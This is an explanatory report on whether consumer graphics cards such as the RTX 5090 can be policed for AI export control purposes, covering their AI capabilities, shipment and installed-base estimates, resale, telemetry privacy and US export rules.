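# Consumer graphics cards and the difficulty of policing them without intrusive telemetry

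## What a consumer graphics card is, and what it would mean to police one

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw video games. A consumer GPU, or gaming card, is designed and marketed for personal computers, mainly for games, while a data-centre GPU goes into a server and has more memory and faster links to other chips. Both kinds can train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Gaming cards are hard to fit into that policy because they can do part of the same work and anybody can buy one in a shop. Whether a government could keep track of them, and what it would have to put inside people's computers to do so, depends first on what these cards are and how they are bought and resold.

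### Why a chip for games also runs AI

A screen at 4K resolution has about 8.3 million pixels, and a game may redraw all of them 60 times a second or more. The GPU colours them by running shaders. NVIDIA, the largest designer of such chips, explains in its white paper on the RTX Blackwell generation that a shader is a small program which, in its basic form, calculates the light, darkness and colour in a 3D scene. Most pixels can be calculated independently of their neighbours, so a chip with many modest arithmetic units does this work faster than a chip with a few fast ones. NVIDIA's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 21,760 of these units.

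A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, suits the same chip. Its basic step takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the products:

$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and f is some simple function applied to the total. The outputs in a layer don't depend on one another, so the chip can compute thousands of them at the same time, much as it does pixels. When there are many sets of inputs, the whole layer becomes a multiplication of two large grids of numbers, called matrices. According to NVIDIA's developer site, the vast majority of a neural network's computation is multiplying and summing matrices. Running a finished model, called inference, means doing this layer after layer. Training adds a pass in the opposite direction, again mostly matrix multiplication, to work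 out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjust it.

The RTX 5090 also has 680 tensor cores, circuits that do only this matrix arithmetic. They are there for games too. NVIDIA's DLSS software has the card draw a frame at low resolution and fill in the rest with a neural network, and NVIDIA says it now generates the vast majority of the pixels in games that use it. A newer feature, Neural Radiance Cache, trains tiny networks on live game data to estimate indirect light. So if an inspector detected a gaming card training a neural network, its owner might just be playing a game.

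### One gaming card beside one data-centre GPU

In slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference, NVIDIA (2025) described its gaming and data-centre Blackwell chips as having the "same architecture". The large differences are in the hardware around the arithmetic units. The table compares the RTX 5090 with Rubin, the data-centre generation after Blackwell, using preliminary Rubin specifications from NVIDIA's HGX server page.

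NVIDIA publishes no price for a single Rubin chip. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated it at $55,000 for bulk buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* in May 2026. The shop price for the gaming card is that of the cheapest new card that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* found in the United States in September 2026.

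| | GeForce RTX 5090 (gaming) | Rubin (data centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 at launch; about $5,000 in shops | about $55,000 (bank's estimate) |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB per second | 22 TB per second |
| Direct link to other GPUs (NVLink) | none | 3.6 TB per second |
| Peak AI throughput, 4-bit numbers | 1.7 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Peak AI throughput, 16-bit numbers | 0.2 petaflops | 4 petaflops |

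A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The throughput figures are "dense", meaning they count only arithmetic the chip performs. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is twice the dense 4-bit figure because NVIDIA assumes the use of a technique that skips zeros.

In raw arithmetic speed, one Rubin equals roughly twenty gaming cards. Memory matters at least as much. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the RTX 5090 can hold a model of at most 16 billion weights, and Rubin one of 144 billion. Using fewer bits per weight reduces the memory needed. NVIDIA gives the example of the image generator FLUX.dev, which needs over 23 GB at 16 bits and less than 10 GB at 4 bits. A model that still does not fit must be split across several cards, which constantly exchange partial results. Rubin chips do that over NVLink. Each gaming card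 has to use an ordinary PCI Express slot on the motherboard, which at full width carries roughly 0.13 TB per second counting both directions, nearly thirty times less than NVLink.

The price row has changed a good deal since *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published before GPT-5 was released. It put high-end gaming cards at less than a tenth of the cost of data-centre GPUs, with three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 would give about a third more 4-bit arithmetic per dollar than Rubin at Morgan Stanley's estimated price. At the September shop price, it gives about half as much as Rubin. (This comparison somewhat favours Rubin. Morgan Stanley's figure for a complete rack of 72 works out at about $108,000 per GPU, which makes the two nearly level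 at the September price, though the gaming card's price excludes the computer it needs.) Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that by mid-November the cheapest air-cooled cards at Newegg, an American retailer, cost at least three times the launch price. Someone stockpiling gaming cards as cheap AI hardware would get much less for their money than IAPS described.

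"Consumer" is also a looser category than the table suggests. NVIDIA uses the RTX 5090's chip in its professional cards too. One of them, the RTX Pro 5500, has 84 GB of memory and as many arithmetic units as the RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards or rebuild them to fit servers. A card is a consumer product largely because of how a firm equips and markets it, and a buyer with the right tools can undo some of that.

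### Why AI policy looks at hardware at all

Governments turned to chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to hold on to. Anyone with a copy of some data, an algorithm or a trained model can make another at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object, and while one person is using its computing power nobody else can use that same power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the general case on four properties:

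- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres in the class above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and compare their measured specifications.
- **Concentration.** The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

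The argument is explicitly about data-centre chips. A footnote limits the term "AI chips" to high-end data-centre products, and the first safeguard that Sastry and colleagues propose is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from the system.

Gaming cards show why the restriction makes sense. Their supply is still concentrated, since the same company designs both kinds of chip and TSMC also makes the RTX 5090's. Regulators could count the cards as they leave the factory. But detecting them from outside mostly doesn't work, because an RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, less than a toaster, and it would take about 174,000 of them to use 100 megawatts. Once a shop sells a gaming card, the power to exclude others from using it also passes to the buyer. A cloud company, by contrast, keeps possession of the chips whose computing power it rents to thousands of users, so a regulator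 can deal with that one company.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to leaving out small hardware. A single copy of a finished model can run on relatively little computing power, so finding the computers that run it is extremely difficult, and they conclude that regulating every use of a model is neither feasible nor desirable. Gaming cards run single copies of modest models well, so this difficulty applies to them.

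### From the designer to the second-hand buyer

NVIDIA designs the chip and TSMC fabricates it. Board makers such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte then mount it on a circuit board with memory, cooling and power connectors, to specifications that vary by firm. The finished product is called an add-in board, and analysts count most card sales in these units. Distributors buy the boards in bulk and sell them to shops and computer builders. The first owner uses the card for some years and may then resell it.

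The records along this route are mostly those that any electronics trade produces, and their quality surely varies. NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons to record how many chips of each type it delivered to each board maker. The board maker puts a serial number on each card, mainly for warranty claims, and keeps an invoice for the distributor that received the shipment. The distributor has invoices for the shops it supplied, but these may not show which serial numbers went to which shop. An online shop has the buyer's name, delivery address and payment record, but a cash sale over the counter may leave little more than a receipt.

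Once a card has been sold, any record of who has it depends on the owner. Some people register a card for its warranty, but many do not. If the owner resells it through an online marketplace, the marketplace has a record but no particular reason to share it with the manufacturer. If the buyer answers a local advertisement and pays in cash, there may be no record at all. Sales counts show how many new cards enter the market, but not who has them three years later.

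Outsiders struggle to follow even the early part of the route. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed a claim from a leaked factory notice that NVIDIA had stopped making the RTX 5090, which NVIDIA did not confirm. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center* reported that the American chain had relabelled the card "Not Carried" while NVIDIA's website still offered it from $1,999. A month later, Newegg had 21 models in stock. These facts are compatible, because board makers, distributors and shops can keep selling inventory for some time after production ends. But the public could not tell whether the most powerful GeForce card was still in production, let alone where the existing ones were.

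### What an authority could ask, and how it could act

An authority might want to know who holds a card, where it is, or what it computes. Debates about chip tracking tend to conflate these questions, although answering one often doesn't help with the others. For example, a location check can place a card in Singapore without revealing who holds it, and a sales record shows only who held it on the day of sale. An export-control officer who suspects diversion (a lawfully sold card ending up with an unauthorised buyer or country) needs to know the card's holder and location. A regulator worried about somebody training a dangerous model needs to know what the card computes, and may care little about where it is.

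The workload is the hardest of these to learn. Sastry and colleagues point out that even for a known data centre, officials could identify the AI models inside only if the owner monitored and reported how customers used the machines, which raises privacy concerns, and also separated AI jobs from everything else. Separating them is harder on a gaming card because games now contain so much AI.

Rules at the point of sale are the least invasive way to police graphics cards. A government can require export licences, or require shops to limit quantities or check buyers' identities. Shops already collect much of the necessary information, so buyers lose little additional privacy. But these rules apply to the seller, so a buyer can resell the card without following them unless the law also covers private resale.

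Limits built into a card work without collecting information about anyone. The RTX 5090's lack of an NVLink connection is one such limit, whatever NVIDIA's reason for leaving it out. IAPS argues that GPU makers have a commercial incentive to make gaming cards worse at large AI jobs, so that businesses buy the expensive products, and that NVIDIA has artificially held down the AI performance of some consumer cards. Such a limit applies to every buyer, including the great majority who only want to play games. One that slowed the tensor cores would also slow DLSS. Some limits can also be removed, as the memory workshops show.

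NVIDIA's driver licence prohibits the use of many consumer cards in data centres, so on paper it governs what owners do long after the sale. But like both of those approaches, it provides no information about how the cards are used. Unless the company has some other source of information, it will have to rely on warranty claims, tips or news reports to learn of breaches. IAPS recommends voiding the warranty of cards suspected of data-centre use in countries of concern, but someone would still have to identify the suspect cards.

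Telemetry, which is data that a device sends about itself to someone else, such as its identity, location or workload, would fill that gap. It can be as narrow as location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place its owner claims, or as broad as a running log of every program. Short of sending inspectors to people's homes, telemetry is the main way to keep monitoring a card after it is sold.

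### When telemetry becomes intrusive

Computers already send out a lot of data about themselves, and much of it bothers nobody. For gaming cards, telemetry counts as intrusive when it is compulsory, tied to a persistent identifier (such as a serial number or a cryptographic key fixed in the chip), sent to a third party, and impossible for the owner to switch off.

The objection changes if any one of these features is missing. A crash report that the user may decline is not compulsory. A count of active cards without identifiers gives only a total, with no information about individuals. A diagnostic log that stays on the owner's machine never reaches a third party. An online game's hardware check stops when the player closes the game.

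The first and last conditions are distinct because compulsion comes from law or contract, while the presence of an off switch depends on engineering. A law could require owners to leave reporting on while the hardware still allowed them to turn it off. Honest gamers would then comply and smugglers would not, so the system would gather data mainly about people who were not its targets. Much of the difficulty in policing consumer cards is that removing the switch makes evasion harder but also takes away everyone else's last means of refusal.

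How intrusive the message is also depends on what it contains and where the card is. A data-centre GPU is usually at a company's address, while a gaming card is more often than not in somebody's home. The gaming card's workload may also include personal files. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 as a way to run AI models on one's own documents, "fully private" on one's own PC.

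## How many graphics cards are sold, installed and resold

Private companies hold the invoices and serial numbers that accompany a card from factory to shop, so outsiders have to work from estimates. Most public estimates come from Jon Peddie Research (JPR), a consulting firm that sells a quarterly report on add-in boards for $3,000 and publishes the headline figures in a free press release. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 11.2 million boards worldwide between July and September 2026, 6.6% fewer than a year earlier. Adding the previous three quarters gives about 47 million boards in a year.

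Shipments usually grow in the third quarter, by an average of 13.6% over ten years. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, attributes this year's fall mainly to memory. AI data centres have taken a growing share of the world's memory production, cards have become more expensive, and some gamers bought early to avoid further price rises.

The latest free figure for the market's value is a year old. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, put it at $8.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, when manufacturers shipped 12.0 million boards, an average of about $730 a board. By mid-2026 the RTX 5090 was selling for over $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. Most of the boards counted must therefore be far cheaper and weaker than the RTX 5090, the card that worries export officials. Prices at the two ends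 of the market don't always move together. Peddie (2025), in *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter*, found that in the second quarter of 2025 entry-level and midrange cards got cheaper while high-end cards got more expensive and most shops ran out of stock.

### What JPR counts and what it leaves out

Add-in boards include more than gaming cards. In a 2021 release that TechPowerUp reposted, JPR said that workstations, servers, cryptocurrency-mining farms and scientific instruments also use them, and that people buy them in new computers or as upgrades. The free totals don't separate these uses, and they don't break shipments down by model or country, so readers can't tell from them how many RTX 5090s shipped or how many cards were versions made only for China.

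Shipment figures also count deliveries to the trade rather than sales to gamers, and some boards sit in warehouses for months. Peddie says PC makers rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter of 2026 and then held back in the third.

For anyone interested in gaming hardware, the biggest omission from counts of add-in boards is gaming laptops, which have their graphics chips soldered in. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 6.1 million laptop GPUs in the second quarter of 2026, while its competitors shipped essentially none. All suppliers together shipped 12.5 million desktop boards in the same quarter. A register of add-in boards would therefore miss about a third of new discrete GPUs (separate chips with their own memory).

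JPR has a second count that includes laptops, but it also includes integrated graphics, the modest GPUs built into ordinary processors. *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, by Peddie, puts this count at 75.5 million GPUs shipped in the second quarter, about a quarter of them discrete. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives 72.8 million for the third quarter. Neither of JPR's counts includes game consoles, which aren't PCs, or second-hand sales, which add no new cards.

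JPR separately estimates data-centre GPU shipments at 3.75 million in the third quarter, so manufacturers shipped only about three desktop boards for every data-centre GPU. An authority that tracked every data-centre GPU would have fewer new devices to follow than one that tracked desktop boards. Most of those devices would be held by far fewer owners, and each would have many times the computing power.

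JPR's attach rate is the number of boards shipped divided by the number of desktop processors shipped. It fell from 89% in the second quarter of 2026 to 65% in the third. The boards include upgrades for computers that people already own, so the rate is not the share of new desktop PCs that came with a discrete GPU, though eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* interpreted it that way. Tom's Hardware inferred from the 89% that most boards in the second quarter went to gamers buying at retail, which seems plausible, although the ratio can't prove it. The difference between preinstalled cards and cards sold separately would matter to a register, because a PC maker can record which card it put in which computer, whereas a card sold separately could end up in any machine.

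### Where the published figures disagree

Much of JPR's arithmetic is consistent. The four quarters of 2025 add up to about 44.3 million boards, close to the 44.8 million JPR uses as the starting point of its latest forecast. Other figures are less consistent. This table compares the quarterly changes JPR printed with the changes calculated from its own totals.

| Quarter | Boards shipped (millions) | Change JPR printed | Change from JPR's totals | NVIDIA's share |
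|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 12.02 | +2.8% | +3.6% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 11.48 | −4.4% | −4.5% | about 94% |
| Q1 2026 | 11.82 | −0.6% | +3.0% | about 90% |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | +10.0% | +5.8% | about 90% |
| Q3 2026 | 11.22 | −9.9% | −10.2% | about 89% |

Rounding explains the small differences but not the ones in the first half of 2026. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* reported a fall to 11.82 million. But Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* had reported only 11.48 million, so shipments had risen. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* then reported 12.5 million, which Tom's Hardware recalculated as a rise of about 5.9%.

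A first-quarter total of about 11.4 million would make both of JPR's percentages roughly right. Perhaps JPR used one figure for the total and another for the growth rates. But the first-quarter release gives annual growth of 28.3%, which fits a total of 11.8 million, not 11.4 million. (The same release later gives 8.3%, presumably with a digit missing.)

JPR's figures differed by more in November 2026. In its report on all PC GPUs, JPR said that desktop board shipments had fallen 4% in the third quarter. A week later, it put the fall at 9.9% in its board report. Applied to 12.5 million, these rates give totals about three-quarters of a million cards apart. The two reports may define desktop boards differently, but JPR doesn't explain how in either free release.

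Whoever ran a register of graphics cards would want an independent total to check whether manufacturers or importers were leaving cards off. With JPR's free figures, they could detect that the register had missed a quarter of the market, but not that it had missed 400,000 cards in three months.

The vendor shares have a similar break. Kundu's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share* reported JPR's figures for the third quarter of 2025, and PC Gamer's *Gamers are buying fewer graphics cards according to a new research report* put the fourth quarter at roughly 94% for NVIDIA and 5% for its rival AMD. JPR then reported that NVIDIA lost 0.4 points in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.1 in the second, which should have left it above 93%, but Tom's Hardware put the second-quarter shares at about 90% for NVIDIA, 8% for AMD and 2% for Intel. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop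 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* gave AMD about 9% in the third quarter, although the changes JPR reported since the end of 2025 would raise it only from 5% to about 5.5%. JPR most likely revised its earlier shares without saying so in the free releases.

NVIDIA dominates in both sets of numbers, so the discrepancy hardly affects the case for starting any register with NVIDIA's delivery records. But a register limited to NVIDIA would miss about 700,000 boards a quarter if NVIDIA's share is 94%, and about 1.2 million if it is 89%.

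Some of the errors are just slips. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter* gives industry shipments of 756 million GPUs in three months, surely ten times the intended figure. Two releases from 2025 give attach rates of 154% and 162%, but the totals beside them imply 53% and 63%. The paid reports may well have fewer errors, but most journalists use the free releases, and so would a legislator's staff looking for a quick number.

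### How many cards are in use

A rule that covered only new cards would need about 47 million entries a year at the current rate. If a rule covered cards already in people's computers, the number of entries would depend on the installed base, for which the public evidence is much weaker. JPR has published for free only a forecast of the installed base several years ahead, and that forecast has changed with every report. The first row below comes from a release that TechPowerUp reposted.

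| JPR report for | Forecast installed base | Forecast ends | Expected yearly change in shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 119 million | 2028 | −6.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 163 million | 2028 | −5.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 152 million | 2029 | −0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 172 million | 2028 in the text, 2029 in the headline | −5.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 183 million | 2029 | −3.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 193 million | 2030 | −2.5% |
| Q3 2026 | paid report only | 2028 | −9.1% |

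Different end years explain part of the change in JPR's forecasts, but not the first jump. Between the reports for the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, JPR raised its forecast of the installed base in 2028 by 44 million cards. Manufacturers shipped only about 29 million boards in the meantime, so those sales couldn't explain the whole increase even if the earlier forecast had assumed none. JPR must also have changed its view of later sales, or of how long people keep their cards. The next revision is harder to explain, because JPR became much more optimistic about sales and extended the forecast by a year, yet lowered its forecast of the installed base by 11 million.

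Kundu reported the 152 million as the projected size of the discrete GPU market by 2029, which readers could mistake for annual sales of more than three times the present level.

A rough independent estimate needs only two numbers. If sales are fairly steady, then

$$N \approx S \times L$$

where N is the number of cards in use, S is the number sold each year and L is the average number of years a card stays in use. Suppose S is 40 million, somewhat below the current rate because 2024 was a poor year. An average life of four years then gives 160 million cards, six years gives 240 million, and eight gives 320 million. JPR's forecast of 193 million equals a little over four years of sales at today's rate.

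Four years looks short for a card's average life. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the five-year-old RTX 3060 was level with the much newer RTX 5070 in one of the Steam Hardware Survey's tables. A year earlier the RTX 3060 was in 4.33% of surveyed computers, and it has since lost only 14% to 18% of that share, depending on which Steam table one uses. Some owners may have bought the card long after its release, so these figures don't establish the average. Still, an authority that used JPR's forecast to plan the registration of existing cards could easily find 50 or 100 million more than it had budgeted for.

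### How many of them are top models

Valve, which owns the online PC game shop Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. Users choose whether to take part, so this telemetry is unintrusive. The survey is the best public evidence of what gamers have in their machines, as opposed to what manufacturers shipped.

The midrange RTX 5070 was the most common card in November 2026. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* lists it in 3.68% of surveyed computers and the RTX 3060 in 3.57%. The share of high-end cards is harder to measure. A Russian news item on the same survey, the-geek.ru's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam*, lists the RTX 5080, NVIDIA's second most powerful current gaming card, at about 1.84%. But it lists the RTX 5070 at 3.91%, so it apparently used a different one of Valve's tables.

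Graphics memory also helps estimate how many top-end cards are in use, since few other cards have 24 GB or more. *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 2.32% of computers in Steam's November survey had 24 GB of graphics memory, down 3.08 points from October, when the share must have been 5.40%. Owners can't have got rid of more than half of their 24 GB cards in a month. TechPowerUp suspects a fault in how the survey reads memory, because the table of card models shows no such drop, but Valve hasn't confirmed a fault.

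The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so it falls outside that class. It costs much more than the RTX 5080, so its share is presumably smaller than 1.84%. So probably between 2% and 7% of Steam users' computers have a card with at least 24 GB. The share among discrete GPUs alone would be a little higher, since some of the surveyed computers have only integrated graphics. For every 100 million computers like those surveyed, this means 2 to 7 million high-memory cards, far fewer than the whole installed base but still a very large number to track individually.

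That range is wide partly because the mix of respondents changes from month to month, which can look like millions of people changing their hardware. The RTX 5070's share fell from over 6% in September to under 4% in November, according to HeadTopics' *Steam-Novemberumfrage*, a repost of a German news item. TechPowerUp connects the September result with a spike in users whose language was Simplified Chinese. These users made up 21.9% of the sample in November, so their habits strongly affect the total.

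The survey has a worse defect for export enforcement, which a larger sample would not fix. It covers only people who play games on Steam and agree to answer, the owners export officers have least reason to look for. It misses gaming cards that someone has moved into servers to run AI models, because those servers don't have Steam installed, and it misses cards stored in a smuggler's warehouse.

### NVIDIA's accounts

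NVIDIA designs the chips on about nine in ten new boards, so its gaming revenue should provide a check on JPR's figures. NVIDIA published gaming revenue separately up to the quarter that ended in January 2026, but stopped in May (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment*). It now counts gaming in a category called Edge Computing, which also includes game consoles and workstations, according to NVIDIA's revenue table, and car chips and robotics, according to PCGamesN. Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters that NVIDIA had published in both formats and confirmed that the new category is the sum of the old ones outside the data centre.

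NVIDIA's Edge Computing business, which includes gaming, brought in $8.2 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the same quarter. How much of the Edge Computing revenue came from gaming is unknown, but it was at most 7% of the company's total revenue.

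Edge Computing revenue is also a poor guide to the number of cards. It grew 42% in a year, while JPR's totals and the reported shares imply that NVIDIA shipped about a tenth fewer desktop boards over roughly the same period. Higher prices may explain some of the difference, but workstations probably explain more. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA moves gaming revenue into new Edge Computing segment*, NVIDIA credited workstations for the category's growth in the spring, while demand for consumer PCs was weaker.

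NVIDIA also divides its revenue into Graphics and Compute & Networking. Graphics revenue is $9.8 billion, which is more than all of Edge Computing, so at least $1.6 billion of it must come from products that NVIDIA counts as data-centre sales. The Graphics figure is therefore not a measure of gaming revenue, and nobody can work out the number of gaming cards from NVIDIA's published accounts. A government could, however, require NVIDIA to hand over its delivery records without collecting anything from gamers.

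### The second-hand market

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many graphics cards people resell each year. The free JPR releases and NVIDIA's accounts cover new products. An online marketplace could count its own listings, but that count would include cards that never sold and leave out private cash sales. It is also uncertain whether resales are rising or falling in 2026. High prices for new cards should attract buyers to used ones, but Peddie observed early in the year that many people who would normally replace their cards were holding off, which leaves fewer used cards for sale.

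The missing number matters a great deal to a register, because a register decays as cards change hands. Suppose a fraction r of cards passes to a new owner each year and nobody reports the transfer. After t years, the share of entries that still name the right owner is

$$(1-r)^t$$

If a tenth of cards change hands each year, 73% of the ownership records are still right after three years and 59% after five. If a fifth do, the figures are 51% and 33%. Both rates are illustrative, and without resale data nobody can say which is closer to the truth. The errors also wouldn't be random, because someone buying cards to divert them has a reason to prefer sellers who won't report the sale.

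Compulsory reporting would slow this decay, but the public would have to file 16 million reports a year, since 160 million cards are in use and a tenth of them change hands each year. Most of the reports would be about one gamer selling an old card to another.

### What an authority could do with market counts

Market counts are good enough to show where a rule would reach the most cards with the least intrusion. Three companies supply practically all the chips for new desktop boards, and one of them supplies about 89%. A government could seek technical limits or delivery records from those companies and their board makers without contacting owners. Until the autumn, JPR expected shipments to fall by 2.5% a year to 2030, which would put them at about 41.5 million in 2028. It now expects 33.6 million that year, so a register of new cards might grow more slowly than this year's sales suggest.

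Shipment estimates are close to useless for detecting diversion. Buying 100,000 gaming cards in one quarter for an unauthorised data centre would be a very large operation, yet it would account for less than 1% of that quarter's shipments. The two reports JPR published in November differ by several times that amount. A surge in sales wouldn't reveal diversion either. When high-end sales jumped in the second quarter of 2026 despite rising prices, JPR's theory was that consumers were rushing to buy before prices rose further. That may be right, but stockpiling by resellers or smugglers would have produced the same total.

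More accurate totals still wouldn't show who owns a card, where it is or what it runs.

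## How US export rules treat gaming cards

US export rules for chips depend on how fast a card model is, what use NVIDIA markets it for and where the shipment is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, can determine the first two once for each model. Officials don't need to know who owns a card or what it runs, which shipment figures don't show, so the rules require no data from gamers. But the limits are public, and since 2023 NVIDIA has designed three cards for China that fall just within them.

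### The 4,800 line and the exceptions above it

BIS keeps a list of goods that need a licence for some or all destinations. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online edition of that list, AI chips come under entry 3A090. The August 2026 text scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, a step that neural networks repeat. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. In practice, the score is the throughput on the specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that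 performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

A data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or above, whatever its size. It can also need one from a TPP of 1,600 upwards if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is high enough. Only the 4,800 threshold matters for gaming cards, because a note exempts chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

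A gaming card that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to any country, unless the exporter can use one of two exceptions. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers most destinations and requires little more than a written purchase order. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered in any of those countries. An exporter using NAC must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and BIS then either confirms that the exporter may use the exception or tells it to apply for a licence.

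BIS's November 2024 text, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, required an exporter's notification to include the card's TPP, its performance density and documents showing how the maker designed and marketed it. Since January 2025, exporters must also state the memory bandwidth, list the end user's approvals from the past 12 months, and say whether the cards will go into a computing cluster and, if so, the cluster's total TPP. These requirements are useful when a company orders 500 cards but less suited to cards that a distributor will sell through shops to thousands of strangers, which may be why NVIDIA built slower cards for China rather than rely on NAC. Neither exception requires a card to report anything after delivery, a gap that the proposed Chip Security Act is meant to fill.

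### What changed in 2025 and 2026

BIS kept the 4,800 line and the exemption below it through both years while changing related rules. In January 2025 it extended worldwide the licence requirement for the most tightly controlled chips, then announced in May that it would not enforce the extension. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) relays BIS guidance that exporters should still seek a licence, or use an exception, when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

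Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The rule opened a route for NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU with a TPP of about 15,800. The RTX 5090 is far below both ceilings but probably gains little. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and that officials still presume denial for re-exports and exports from abroad. Board makers assemble most gaming cards in Asia, so they would have to ship them to China through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review.

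Other amendments concern particular recipients. In July 2026, for example, BIS approved government agencies of the United Arab Emirates to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

### Scoring four cards

The control list requires TPP to be calculated from dense throughput, which is half the sparse figure that NVIDIA usually advertises. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest one counts. The RTX 5090's advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second therefore becomes 1,676, and multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 6,704.

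The figures for the other three cards can be worked out the same way. NVIDIA lists the older RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or about 661 trillion dense. The RTX 4090 D, made for China, has the same top clock speed but 14,592 arithmetic units instead of 16,384, which reduces throughput by 11%. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 D, also made for China, at 2,375 trillion operations per second at 4 bits.

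| Card | Dense throughput (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP | Distance from 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 8 | 5,285 | 10% above |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 | 8 | 4,707 | 2% below |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 40% above |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,188 | 4 | 4,750 | 1% below |

It is easy to miscalculate a card's score by using the wrong performance figure. The 5090 D would score 9,500 with the advertised sparse figure and appear to be far over the limit. The full RTX 5090 would appear exempt if it were scored only on its dense 16-bit figure of about 0.2 petaflops, which gives about 3,350. NVIDIA makes its gaming cards relatively slow at the high-precision 16-bit arithmetic measured by that figure, so the RTX 5090 is controlled because the rules require using the highest score.

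### From the 4090 to the 5090 D V2

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) traces the controls to a rule of 7 October 2022. That rule already used the performance threshold of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that also had very fast links to other chips. The RTX 4090 met the threshold but had no such links, so NVIDIA could keep selling it in China.

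A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones that did not include interconnect bandwidth. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered the RTX 4090. At the end of December, about ten weeks after the rule's publication, NVIDIA announced the RTX 4090 D, a legal replacement with 89% of the original's throughput.

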